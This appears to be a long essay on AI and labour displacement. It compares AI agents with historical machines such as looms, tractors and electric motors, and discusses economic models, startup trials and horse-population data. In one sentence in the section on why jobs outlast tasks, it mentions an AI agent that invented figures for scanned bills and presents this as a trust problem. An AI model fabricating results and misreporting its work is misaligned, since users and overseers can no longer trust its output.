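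Tasks done with AI tended to come in runs. The average run was 1.45 tasks long in the occupations and 1.16 steps long in the business processes, both longer than when the economists shuffled the tasks at random. These runs are still very short, since an AI task with no other AI task next to it counts as a run of one.

Similar tasks appear in different occupations, so they can be compared when the tasks around them differ. After allowing for differences between kinds of occupation or kinds of task, AI was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before, and likewise for the one just after. This is a large difference, since AI did only about 13 percent of the tasks overall. Whether AI did the tasks two places away made no clear difference.

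The prediction about scattered steps had weaker support. In the business processes, AI did a smaller share of the work where the steps that suited it were spread out. In the occupations, the economists could not distinguish the effect from zero. They think this is because a language model had guessed the order of the steps. That is plausible, but the data on business processes also had a weakness. It did not record AI use, so the economists used the record for the most similar O*NET task. Many steps had no good match, and only 4 percent of them counted as done by AI.

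All these results are correlations. People might use AI for neighbouring tasks because they already have the right files open in it, or because those tasks are similar in ways the data miss. The data also do not record who checked what, so two AI tasks in a row could be a chain with one check or two tasks that a person checked separately. The model's main claim is about the difference between these two cases.

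### Startups that learned from other firms

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 515 fast-growing startups, which provides causal evidence that firms gain from finding new places to use AI. A randomly chosen group saw how other firms had reorganized production around AI. According to Demirer and colleagues, that group and the rest had the same tools and training, so they differed in what the founders learned about reorganizing.

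The startups in the informed group found 44 percent more uses for AI than the other group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also sought 39.5 percent less outside investment, while their demand for labour did not change.

Startups were chosen at random to receive the information, so the information probably caused these differences. The largest revenue gains came in the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup may have gained much less than the average. The trial also did not compare reorganization with a drop-in worker. It shows that many founders had overlooked valuable uses of AI that they could already have adopted, a problem that a true drop-in worker might avoid. Startups have few established routines, so an older company might find the same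 changes much harder.

In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. Their sample included companies from Y Combinator, a programme that invests in startups, and other American firms that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024. The AI-native firms were 25 percent smaller, and their hierarchies were flatter by about half a level of seniority. Their share of engineers was 13 percent higher, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent lower. Investors valued the two kinds of firm about equally, so the AI-native firms' valuation per employee was about a third higher.

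This comparison is descriptive. The founders who chose to build their firms around AI may have differed from other founders in skill or in how many people they wanted to manage. Investors' enthusiasm for AI could also have raised the firms' valuations without any gain in output per employee.

Kim and Koning find that AI-native firms stay small largely by building AI into what they sell, and not only by giving their staff AI tools. For example, a firm might sell software that answers customers' questions instead of employing analysts to answer them. Because the firm has redesigned the work, it never creates the analyst job that an AI agent could fill by copying a human worker.

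### Moving the boundaries of jobs

Employees are also using AI for tasks that used to belong to other people's jobs. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from ChatGPT users in the United States. Tasks that normally belong to another occupation made up 16.8 percent of all work messages. They made up 43.5 percent when the analysis excluded general work common to many jobs, such as summarizing and scheduling. With the same exclusion, the share was 77 percent for customer service workers, 75 percent for designers and 53 percent for marketers.

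A salesperson who explores customer data with ChatGPT no longer has to wait for an analyst, which removes one hand-off. But a message to ChatGPT doesn't show that a task was finished, and the study has no comparable figure from before ChatGPT. People may just be asking about what they know least, as they once asked a colleague or a search engine.

Clients' requests to freelancers have changed in a similar way. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares job postings that involve AI with others. The AI postings included only slightly more tasks on average (3.35 against 3.19), but 8.4 percent of their task pairs had rarely appeared together before generative AI, compared with 2.4 percent in other postings. Nearly all of these unusual pairs joined two tasks that were each already familiar.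 For example, a posting might combine AI-generated video with editing and animation.

Fixed budgets for AI projects were about 52 percent larger than for other work in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. Clients therefore seem to have bought bigger projects rather than paid much higher rates. The study does not establish that AI made the projects bigger, since clients with ambitious plans may also be the ones who want AI. The share of Upwork postings for content writing fell sharply, but this does not measure employment.

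Economists disagree about whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a firm pays a worker for all the skills a job needs, even while the worker is using only one of them. Suppose one task takes an hour and needs a skill worth $60 an hour, and the next takes two hours and needs a skill worth $20 an hour. One person doing both earns $80 an hour for three hours, or $240. Two specialists cost $100, plus the time the first spends explaining the work to the second. If the explanation takes three hours at $60 an hour, the total is $280, so one broad job is cheaper. If AI summarizes the work well enough to cut the explanation to one hour, the total falls to $160, and two narrow jobs are cheaper.

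AI can also lead firms to combine more tasks into one job. If a worker only has to check a task rather than perform it, the work needs less skill, and the firm can add it to someone else's job more cheaply. In the model, AI can therefore split jobs or widen them. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, proposes that automation splits a job when the machine has a standard way of receiving and returning work. It tends to widen the job when running the machine takes knowledge that only the person doing the job has.

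### Why a job may outlast its tasks

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that employers pay for jobs, not separate tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to take a task out of a job. When this cost is low (a weak bundle), AI takes over some tasks and the person's job shrinks. When it is high (a strong bundle), AI makes the person better at the job but does not remove them from it. Serôdio gives the example of radiology. Software may classify images better than a radiologist, but the radiologist also talks to patients, makes clinical judgements and trains others, and separating these tasks may cost more than it saves.

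Serôdio lists several reasons why tasks stay together in one job: dividing them takes coordination, one badly done task can spoil the value of all the others, and doing one task can teach a worker to do the next one better. The effect of automation also depends on how much expertise the automated task needed, because removing the easy parts of a job can raise its wage while reducing the number of people who hold it.

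These reasons are strong against AI that can do only part of a job, but much weaker against a drop-in worker, which would take over the whole bundle. An agent that could read the scans, talk to the patients and learn from both would keep the tasks together and gain the advantages of doing so. Serôdio accepts that automation still happens once AI can do all the tasks more cheaply. Gans adds that a strong bundle may protect the senior job while a junior one disappears, if the junior worker did the task that AI now performs.

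Serôdio therefore relies more on the reasons firms employ people. A contract cannot list everything that may need doing, so an employer pays a fixed wage for the right to decide later what the worker will do. The employer cannot fully observe a worker's effort or judgement, and the worker cannot verify the employer's plans, so each has to trust the other. He thinks that greater intelligence does not remove these problems and that ending all paid work would mean redesigning the institutions that developed around them.

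This argument explains why such a change could be slow, but it is less convincing as a reason to keep hiring people. Like an employee, an agent that follows new instructions as they arise would save a firm from having to write a complete contract, and it needs no promises about its future career. Trust is a harder problem, because the agent that invented figures for the scanned bills had information about its own work that its user lacked. A firm would still have to pay someone to check the agent's work or accept the risk of leaving it unchecked.

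## What the cases share and where they differ

Inventors copied some features of the old work much more often than others. The table below compares the main machines with whoever or whatever did the work before. "Yes" means the machine kept a feature largely unchanged, "part" means it kept some of the feature, and "aim" means its makers are still trying to keep it. For horses, "tools" means the wagons or implements they pulled.

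| Machine | Body and motions | Tools | Steps | Job | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunton's walking locomotive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Abandoned |
| Plain-wheeled locomotive | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Lasted |
| Samson Iron Horse | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Abandoned |
| Farmall tractor | No | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Lasted |
| Cartwright's first loom | No | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Abandoned |
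| Later power looms | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Lasted |
| Babbage's engine | No | No | Yes | Part | Yes | Unfinished |
| Desk calculator | No | No | Part | No | Yes | Lasted |
| Stored-program computer | No | No | Part | No | No | Lasted |
| Pincer sewing machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Abandoned |
| Thimonnier's sewing machine | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Brief use |
| Lockstitch sewing machine | No | Part | No | No | Part | Lasted |
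| Paige Compositor | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Abandoned |
| Linotype | No | No | Part | Part | Yes | Lasted |
| Spinning mule | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Lasted |
| Ring frame | No | Part | Part | No | Yes | Lasted |
| Shelf-carrying warehouse robots | No | No | No | No | Yes | Lasted |
| Humanoid robots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Aim | Yes | Undecided |
| AI agents in offices | No | No | Yes | Aim | Yes | Undecided |

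Of the ten machines that lasted, only the mule copied a body and its motions, and only in part. None took over a whole job unchanged. But six kept the old tools at least in part, eight kept at least some of the steps, and nine made all or part of the old product. Copied features can last a long time, as the shuttle did in power looms.

Copying the steps was no advantage in itself, though. All seven machines that failed to last followed the old steps closely, compared with four of the ten that lasted. The clearest difference is in the body and motions, which four of the seven failures copied at least partly. These are small numbers, and several scores are debatable. For example, someone who thinks the mule's carriage fully reproduced the spinner's arm would count the mule as a lasting machine that copied a body.

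The table is also weak evidence about general-purpose machines, because most of the machines in it are specialized. Only the stored-program computer is fully general-purpose. The Farmall and the desk calculator had many uses, but only within farming and arithmetic.

### Why redesign often works better

Workers do some things only because of their own limits, as when hand sewers let go of the needle at every stitch. Office workers have similar habits. Wang and colleagues noticed that people often reread their instructions during long tasks, perhaps because they could not remember every detail, whereas agents did not. The agents also had little need for menus and buttons designed for human eyes and hands.

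A habit that looks like a workaround may have a second purpose, however, so designers should find out everything it does before removing it. Wang and colleagues suggest that rereading also keeps people from acting on false assumptions. Some of the agents made that kind of mistake, such as grouping entries by date when nobody had asked them to.

Redesign also works because people can change the surroundings to suit a machine. Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, calls this "enveloping", after the envelope, the space in which an industrial robot can work. A dishwasher, for example, is a waterproof box built around a few simple abilities, rather than an android that washes dishes at a sink. Floridi distinguishes difficulty, the skill a task demands, from complexity, the amount of computation it takes. Tying shoelaces takes skill but little computation,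 while chess takes a lot of computation but is easy in the sense that anyone can move the pieces. He argues that machines cope well with complexity and badly with difficulty, so engineers should arrange the surroundings to turn difficult tasks into complex ones.

The same task can suit a machine in one place and a person in another. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, points out that robots fitted windscreens in car factories while repair companies still sent technicians to replace broken ones. On an assembly line, every car arrives in a known position with an empty frame, whereas a repairer has to remove the broken glass and prepare whatever frame is there. Changing the surroundings to suit a machine can be a huge undertaking. Autor cites an estimate that roads, car parks and other sealed surfaces cover about 43,000 square miles of the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii,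 roughly the area of Ohio.

Sometimes the product can change, as when electronic computers made printed tables unnecessary. Floridi gives the example of shoes. In 2017 the head of Adidas complained that no machine could put a lace into a shoe, but Nike had already brought out a shoe with no laces to tie, which tightened itself with a sensor, a motor and cables. Most people still wear ordinary laces, though, so a redesigned product can solve an engineering problem without replacing the old one.

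### Conditions that favour copying

Copying has an advantage where nobody can change the surroundings, or where changing them would cost more than it saved. Rao, in *Can Robots Yearn For Phantom Limbs?*, compares a hand with a spanner, which turns a nut with much more force, but only if the nut is the right size. A hand can turn objects of many shapes in almost any setting. He defends legs on the same grounds, because they can cross more kinds of terrain than wheels. This is a good argument for a robot that visits strangers' homes, but a poor one for a warehouse robot, because the warehouse's owner can level the floor.

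A copy also fits more easily into a system that other people control. Yarn spun on mules fitted the shuttles that Lancashire's weavers already owned, and an office agent has to deliver a Word document if that is what the client opens. In such cases the machine must copy the product, or at least the part that the next person handles, but it can work differently inside.

Copying a movement or step is worthwhile if it improves the product, as the mule's gentle drawing of the cotton did. It is also sensible when nobody can say which steps matter. Wang and colleagues divide office tasks by how easily a program can do them. A program cleans a spreadsheet faster and more accurately than a person clicking through it. No program is sure to work for reading scanned bills, so a description of the human method helped. Logo design lies between the two, and they think it is unclear whether developers should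 write better programs for it or imitate designers more closely.

Volume also matters, because a general-purpose copy is better suited to many small jobs than to one large job. Small workshops, households and much office work fit this pattern better than the textile mills, newspapers and warehouses that supplied most of the successful redesigns.

### Forgotten failures and flexible definitions

People remember successful redesigns because they still use them, while most failed ones have disappeared. Suppose inventors in some trade try 200 redesigns and 20 copies, and one in twenty of each succeeds, leaving ten redesigns and one copy. Anyone who looked only at the survivors would conclude that redesign worked much better, although both succeeded at the same rate.

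Failed copies are also more memorable than failed redesigns. Writers still mention the locomotive with legs, but few can name any of the roughly 120 American tractor makers that left the business between 1921 and 1924. Most of those companies presumably sold machines that looked nothing like a horse. The table has the same bias, since Cartwright's upright loom is the only clear redesign among its seven failures. A fair test would count every attempt, and no one has done that for any of these trades. Sewing, typesetting and spinning come closest to such a test because copies and redesigns competed in those trades, and the closer copy lost in two of the three.

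Forecasts avoid the problem. In 2019 Floridi predicted that box-like machines such as Effie and FoldiMate would iron people's shirts, rather than androids such as TEO, a 1.8-metre-tall robot that Spanish researchers had taught to iron. Because he named the machines, their failures count as well as their successes. His forecast would be wrong if androids took over the ironing, or if neither kind of machine did and people went on ironing by hand.

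Another objection is that no evidence can count against the claim if the meaning of "form" changes from case to case. Someone can call the power loom a redesign because it has no arms, then call the pincer sewing machine a copy because it used an ordinary needle. Any success can be classed as a redesign this way, and any failure as a copy. Choosing one meaning before looking at the outcomes avoids this problem. The claim that successful machines rarely copy form is false if "form" means tools and steps, but these cases support it if "form" means the body and its motions.

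A counterexample at that level would be a machine that copied a body and its motions and outsold purpose-built rivals for years among buyers who were free to change their surroundings. It would count if parcel companies building new depots chose humanoids over conveyors and sorters because humanoids cost less per parcel. Humanoids in old buildings with stairs would not refute the claim, because their buyers would have had little choice. They would still displace workers, so a forecaster should care about both cases.

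### Whether people resemble horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in several works. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used the tractor to criticize output per worker, a common measure of productivity. If tractors replace horses and the harvest stays the same, the harvest per horse rises even though horses are becoming less useful. Output per worker can likewise rise as machines make most workers unnecessary.

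Leontief went further in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that a machine could in principle replace anyone who worked by following specific instructions, and that the role of labour would shrink as the role of horses had. Displaced workers, like displaced horses, would not necessarily find other jobs. Lower wages would only delay replacement, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor, because machines can keep improving and there is a limit to how far anyone can cut rations or wages.

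This view is consistent with a long period of growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who note that the number of American horses and mules increased sixfold between 1840 and 1900, despite railways and the telegraph. But Leontief's fears have not come true so far. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 but, as *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out, has generally stayed far below that level since.

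Leontief recognized a limit to the comparison. "Human beings are not horses", he wrote in 1979, because they can reason and vote. In 1983 he added that if horses had been able to vote, Congress could have kept 20 million unemployed horses at pasture. He proposed shorter working hours and payments to supplement wages. His argument was thus about the market value of labour, and he did not think people had to accept the market outcome.

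Horton, in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, replies that horses were replaced because they were so specialized. They worked in many places but supplied only physical force, so one better source of force could replace nearly all of them. Most low-paid jobs now mix physical, mental and emotional skills. A truck driver may also take stock, sell goods and make simple repairs. If trucks drove themselves, drivers could move with little training to many other jobs with similar pay. Horton lists hourly wages of $16.38 for light truck drivers, $16.62 for customer service representatives and $17.57 for construction labourers. Accountants earned $36.19 an hour but would need long retraining for most jobs that paid as well, so Horton thinks they are more like horses than truck drivers are.

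This reply works well against a machine that does one thing. It is weaker against AI that can do many kinds of office work, because the jobs a displaced worker might move to could shrink at the same time. The forecasting group RethinkX makes this objection, arguing that being adaptable helps only if there is work that machines cannot do. When railways took over long journeys, horses still had the short ones, until motor vehicles took over those too. Horton's argument still applies to work that combines judgement with handling objects, as long as robots remain slow and unreliable at it.

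### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Many economists answer Leontief with the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that people gain by specializing in the work where their relative disadvantage is smallest, even if a machine is better at everything. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, and two co-authors argued in 2015 that most workers would therefore still have useful tasks.

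The theory is correct about who should do which task, but the work may still not pay for the worker's upkeep. In the earlier example, the horse's best use was ploughing one acre a day, which freed the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. The value of the horse's work therefore depends on the price of haulage. In the invented figures below, the horse's upkeep starts at 60 cents a day, half for feed and half for stabling and care.

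| Situation | Price per ton-mile | Value the horse adds | Upkeep | Daily gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few tractors | 10 cents | $1.00 | 60 cents | 40 cents |
| More tractors | 5 cents | 50 cents | 60 cents | −10 cents |
| More tractors, feed at half price | 5 cents | 50 cents | 45 cents | 5 cents |
| Many tractors, feed at half price | 4 cents | 40 cents | 45 cents | −5 cents |

The horse has the same comparative advantage in ploughing in every row. Cheaper feed keeps it in work for a time, and the price of hay did fall by half between 1910 and 1930. But tractors did not make stables, vets or the farmer's time cheaper to the same extent. A commenter on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* adds that horses may also have become less productive, because towns rebuilt their roads for cars and removed the places to tie up a horse. A person whose job is mostly talking to colleagues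 could likewise become less productive if AI replaced most of those colleagues.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok has a different explanation for why people will fare better than horses did. He argues that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, better by about the same factor at every task. AI's advantage over people, he says, varies greatly from task to task, so people can specialize. But the horse in the example loses even though the tractor's advantage is uneven, at five times for ploughing and ten times for haulage. The advantage of real tractors was even less uniform, since early ones ploughed well but could not cultivate corn at all. Tabarrok also accepts that specializing may not raise wages if the price of what people make falls faster than their output grows.

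He has a better argument in the fact that people can use new technology and horses cannot drive tractors. Even so, horses benefited from investment when their owners built canals, and the investment went elsewhere once engines offered a better return. The author of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sketches this problem as a formula in the same discussion:

output = A_h L^α K_h^(1−α) + A_r K_r

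In the left-hand term, L workers use equipment K_h, while in the right-hand term, machines K_r work alone. A_h and A_r measure how productive each technology is, and α is usually about two-thirds. Investors move capital between the two until it earns the same return in both. The wage then grows at roughly 1.5 times the growth rate of A_h minus half the growth rate of A_r.

In this model, if technology for workers improves by 2 percent a year and technology for unaided machines by 10 percent, wages fall by about 2 percent a year and halve in about 35 years. To keep wages steady, technology for workers would have to improve by about 3.3 percent a year. People can therefore become poorer even though the technology they use keeps improving. The result depends on the two growth rates, which the model does not explain.

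The model also has only one product, so it cannot show what people would buy with the money that automation saved them. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, builds his case on that question. Demand for human labour would disappear completely only if no purchase involved a person at any point in its supply chain. Albrecht expects people to spend their savings on services such as care, teaching and live performance. He cites research attributing more than 75 percent of the historical shift towards services to rising incomes rather than changing prices. He also points out that workers receive 67 percent of the value added in the industries that use the most software, and 55 percent in those that use the least. That comparison is weak evidence, because industries with many office workers have more reason to buy software.

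Albrecht then supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy and that labour makes up at least 30 percent of the cost of the rest. Workers would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent, of all spending. He calls this a lower bound, but it depends on the assumption that 15 percent of spending stays with human work. If workers receive 60 percent of income today, the economy would have to grow about 13-fold for a 4.5 percent share to equal their present pay.

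The economist Philip Trammell argues that AI will keep inventing products that compete with human services, an objection Albrecht takes seriously. Original Coca-Cola, for example, once had half the American soda market, but its share fell below 20 percent as new drinks appeared, even though people still liked it. Albrecht replies that such competition would have to draw spending away from every kind of human service at once.

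That reply sets a very low standard. American horses never disappeared either, and millions still work in racing and recreation, where customers want a horse in particular. By Albrecht's definition, horses also avoided the "horse outcome". Demand for human labour could fall much less than demand for horses did and still be a disaster for people who live on wages. Given his argument, it seems unlikely that paid work will disappear completely, but the argument gives little assurance about how much work will remain or what it will pay.

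The answer may also differ between groups of workers. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) suggests that people can be "horses and coal and a thousand other things", depending on their industry and place. Coal is the opposite case to horses, because Britain burned more of it as steam engines became more efficient. The same AI model could affect a translator and a home health aide just as differently.

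### How AI differs from earlier machines

Mergenthaler had to work out which parts of a compositor's work a machine needed. Developers of AI models can leave much of that analysis to training. In Autor's example of recognizing a chair, a rule that requires legs and a back will miss some chairs, and a looser rule will include some tables. A model trained on many labelled pictures can learn the distinction without anyone stating it. AI can therefore copy skills that people cannot explain, but it may also copy habits that serve no purpose for a machine.

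AI can sometimes learn without human examples. Floridi describes AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. This was possible because the rules of chess define every legal move and determine who has won. A hospital or a sales department has no such rules, so a model for that kind of work depends more on records of what people have done.

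Many AI systems also take instructions in ordinary language. A manager can give an AI agent a new task in a paragraph, whereas operators had to rewire ENIAC for each new problem. This makes it much cheaper to set up a copy for each new use, which favours copying where volumes are small.

Software is also far cheaper to duplicate than a loom or a tractor, but the cost of developing it still matters. *AI and Scale* (2026) models AI as having a fixed cost for training and a running cost for each use. Suppose training a system to inspect parts costs $100,000, and each inspection then costs 1 cent, compared with 10 cents for a person. The system pays for itself only after about 1.1 million inspections. In a version of the model for computer vision, scale accounts for about 63 percent of the variation between tasks in AI's comparative advantage. Scale matters less when a general-purpose model can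 do a new task from instructions, without further training.

Finally, AI may help to redesign the work it starts out copying. An agent that cleans the same spreadsheet every week can write a program that does the job without the agent. If AI cut the set-up costs in the earlier example to 1,000 for copying and 20,000 for redesign, the break-even point would fall from 30,000 units to about 6,300, and copying would be a short stage before redesign.

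Reorganizing a company is harder than writing a program. In the startup trial, founders evidently needed more than AI tools to work out what to change.

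## Forecasting when workers will be displaced

In his December 2025 essay *Horses*, Anthropic researcher Andy Jones argued that a machine can improve steadily for generations and then, within a few years, displace the people or animals that did the work. Engines improved for about two centuries while horses stayed in wide use. Then, Jones wrote, 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He saw the same pattern in chess programs and in part of his own job. If he is right, employment figures are of little use for predicting displacement, because they stay high until the machine catches up.

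### How suddenly the horses went

Census data do not support the 90 percent figure. The numbers below for horses and mules on farms come from USDA's table *Horses and Mules* in the report on the 1959 farm census.

| Period | At the start (millions) | At the end (millions) | Change | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1930 | 25.2 | 18.9 | −25% | 2.8% |
| 1930–1940 | 18.9 | 13.9 | −26% | 3.0% |
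| 1940–1950 | 13.9 | 7.6 | −45% | 5.9% |
| 1950–1959 | 7.6 | 3.0 | −61% | 9.5% |

The number of horses and mules on U.S. farms fell by 60 percent between 1930 and 1950. Horses alone fell by the same percentage, from 13.5 million to 5.4 million, according to USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*. Including horses kept off farms would barely change the figure, because fewer than 400,000 remained by 1925. The number did fall by nearly 90 percent, but over the longer period from 1920 to 1959. The decline also varied by region. From 1930 to 1950 the number dropped by 78 percent in Illinois and by 44 percent across the South.

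Jones's point about speed holds better for town horses than for farm horses. The number of horses in towns fell by 82 percent in the five years after 1920. Motor vehicles could do nearly everything a town horse did, while the tractors of the early 1920s could do only part of a farm horse's work. A machine seems to displace its predecessor more suddenly when it can take over more of the work at once.

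Counting animals also hides how little work some of them were doing. Csorba reports in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that the average horse-drawn machine covered far less than half as many acres in 1956 as in 1941, and that the remaining animals mostly pulled light implements such as planters and cultivators. Tracking hours of horse work would have revealed the decline earlier than counting horses.

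### What chess ratings imply

Jones wrote that chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year. By his account, a grandmaster would have won 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 and lost 90 percent ten years later. The Elo system, which chess players use to rate one another, allows a check. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An expected score of 90 percent takes a lead of about 382 points, and a score of 10 percent means trailing by the same amount. A program therefore has to gain about 763 points to go from one to the other. At 50 points a year, that takes 15 years.

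| Years of progress at 50 points a year | Program's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 15 | 89% |

Programs would have had to gain about 76 rating points a year to make the change in ten years. The starting date is also debatable, since Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, though on special hardware. Jones is right that steady progress in ratings produces uneven progress in results. The expected score rises by about 3 percentage points in the first year and by about 7 a year in the middle. But a forecaster with a list of ratings could have followed that rise.

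Chess is also a poor example of displacement. Programs have beaten the best human players for about two decades, yet people still make a living from chess, because audiences want to watch people play.

Jones's job is a better example. He used to spend much of his time answering technical questions from new colleagues. Within about six months of becoming good enough to answer some of them, Claude was answering most, as well as many that nobody would have taken to a busy colleague. Each colleague could switch alone, and the company had no equipment to scrap or other steps to rearrange. Jones still kept his job, although he lost this task.

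### Four clocks

Jones's comparisons mostly measure how good the machine is. Displacement also depends on other things that change at their own speeds, so it helps to consider four separate timelines.

- Quality: how well, quickly and cheaply the machine does a given piece of work.
- Scope of use: how many of the old performer's uses the machine can serve.
- Redesign: how long people take to rearrange the work to suit the machine.
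- Replacement: how long existing equipment, animals and staff stay in place once a better arrangement is available.

Suppose a machine will be good enough in two years and will cover enough uses in four, while working out a new arrangement will take six. Replacing the old equipment and staff can begin only after all three and takes another three years, so displacement is complete after nine years. If the machine is good enough after one year instead of two, displacement still takes nine years. If working out the arrangement takes three years instead of six, displacement is complete after seven years. This saves only two years because replacement must still wait until year four, when the machine covers enough uses.

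The table below gives a judgement of which clock ran slowest in each of the historical cases.

| Work | Slowest clock | What people were waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Coaches beside the Liverpool–Manchester railway | Quality | A locomotive and track that worked |
| Horses in towns | Scope | Engines that could go to the door |
| Farm horses | Scope, then replacement | Tractors that could work in growing corn, then the ageing of the horses |
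| Hand weaving | Redesign, then replacement | A separate machine for dressing the warp, then weavers leaving a trade that no longer paid |
| Human computers | Quality, then scope | Fast electronic machines, then stored programs that made it easy to change the calculation |
| Hand sewing | Quality | A reliable stitch and a continuous feed for the cloth |
| Hand typesetting | Quality | A machine simple enough to run all day |
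| Mule spinning in Lancashire | Scope, then replacement | Ring frames that suited fine yarn, then the retirement of old mills |
| Walking the aisles of a warehouse | Redesign | Shelves that could travel to the picker |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Manuelli and Seshadri would put farm horses under quality, since they explain the tractor's slow spread by its improving design and by wages. But no single factor delayed replacement longest in every trade, so a forecast based on only one will sometimes be decades out. Factory electrification, which economists often compare with computers and AI, is the clearest case in which quality was not the problem.

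### Electric motors in old factories

Until the late nineteenth century, most factories ran on a single steam engine or waterwheel. It turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. The whole system turned all day, even if few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

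American manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883, and reliable motors of more than one horsepower went on sale in 1885. Over the next forty years, factories used motors in three ways.

- One large motor took the place of the steam engine and turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms.
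- Several motors each drove a group of machines through a short shaft. General Electric won a contract for a South Carolina mill in 1893 by proposing seventeen motors mounted on the ceiling, although its bid was the most expensive.
- Each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared. A few manufacturers did this before 1900, but it became the usual method only in the 1920s.

Replacing a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor left the rest of the factory unchanged. Using separate motors for groups of machines typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was at most about 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of the total.

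Separate motors for each machine usually cost more to install. Because every motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. But the owner could arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up under a shaft. Removing the belts made room overhead for cranes, lamps and skylights. Workers could set a machine's speed more precisely, and a factory could add a wing without rehanging its shafts. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. His evidence came from firms that had chosen to report their results, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

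The table shows Devine's figures for the electric share of machine-driving capacity alongside indexes of hours worked and output per hour in American manufacturing.

| Year | Electric share | Hours worked (1879 = 100) | Output per hour (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 184 | 146 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 256 | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 320 | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 305 | 322 |

By 1919 motors supplied more than half of the power, yet output per hour had risen only 12 percent in the previous ten years. It rose 72 percent in the next ten. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so they looked for causes that affected all of manufacturing rather than separate inventions in each trade.

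### Why owners kept the old plant

The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", which Pethokoukis (2023) quotes at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. David blamed "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for steam or water power. The new layouts also needed experienced architects and engineers, who had to learn from one kind of factory after another.

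An owner compares the running cost of the old plant, whose building cost is already spent, with the full cost of a new one. In an invented example, each unit from an old factory costs $60 in wages and $40 in other running costs, for a total of $100. A new electric factory would need $45 in wages, $35 in other running costs and $25 to repay the investment, for a total of $105. The owner keeps the old factory, even though the new one would be cheaper to run. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way, so they will choose the electric design.

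Suppose wages rise by 50 percent. A unit then costs $130 to make in the old factory and $127.50 in the new one, so the owner replaces a plant that still works. Something like this happened in the United States. David and Wright report that industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended. They attribute the surge in productivity to higher wages and electrification together, so it is hard to say how fast electrification alone would have changed factories.

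Other parts of the system were also late. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for individual motors. Factories generated 64 percent of the electricity for their motors in 1909, and they did not buy most of it from power companies until 1919, when those companies had become cheap and reliable suppliers. Some owners never changed, and a shoe factory in Maine was still driving its old shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

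Factories could sometimes profit from a new source of power without being redesigned. When American mills changed from waterwheels to steam engines earlier in the nineteenth century, they kept the same shafts and much the same layouts. Devine writes that they switched mainly because steam could be cheaper and was available in more places and seasons.

Electrification did not eliminate factory work either. Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturing output grew by 64 percent and hours worked fell by about 5 percent. By 1948, hours were a third higher than in 1929. A forecaster in 1919 who correctly predicted the jump in output per hour but assumed constant output would have expected hours to fall by about 42 percent.

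### Two ways to misjudge a job

Most forecasters of displacement list the tasks workers do and judge which ones a machine could do. This can underestimate displacement, because a machine can end a job without being able to do it the way a person did. An electronic computer could not have filled in one of de Prony's sheets with a quill, and a warehouse robot that carries shelves cannot pick up a box of tea, but both removed work by making it unnecessary.

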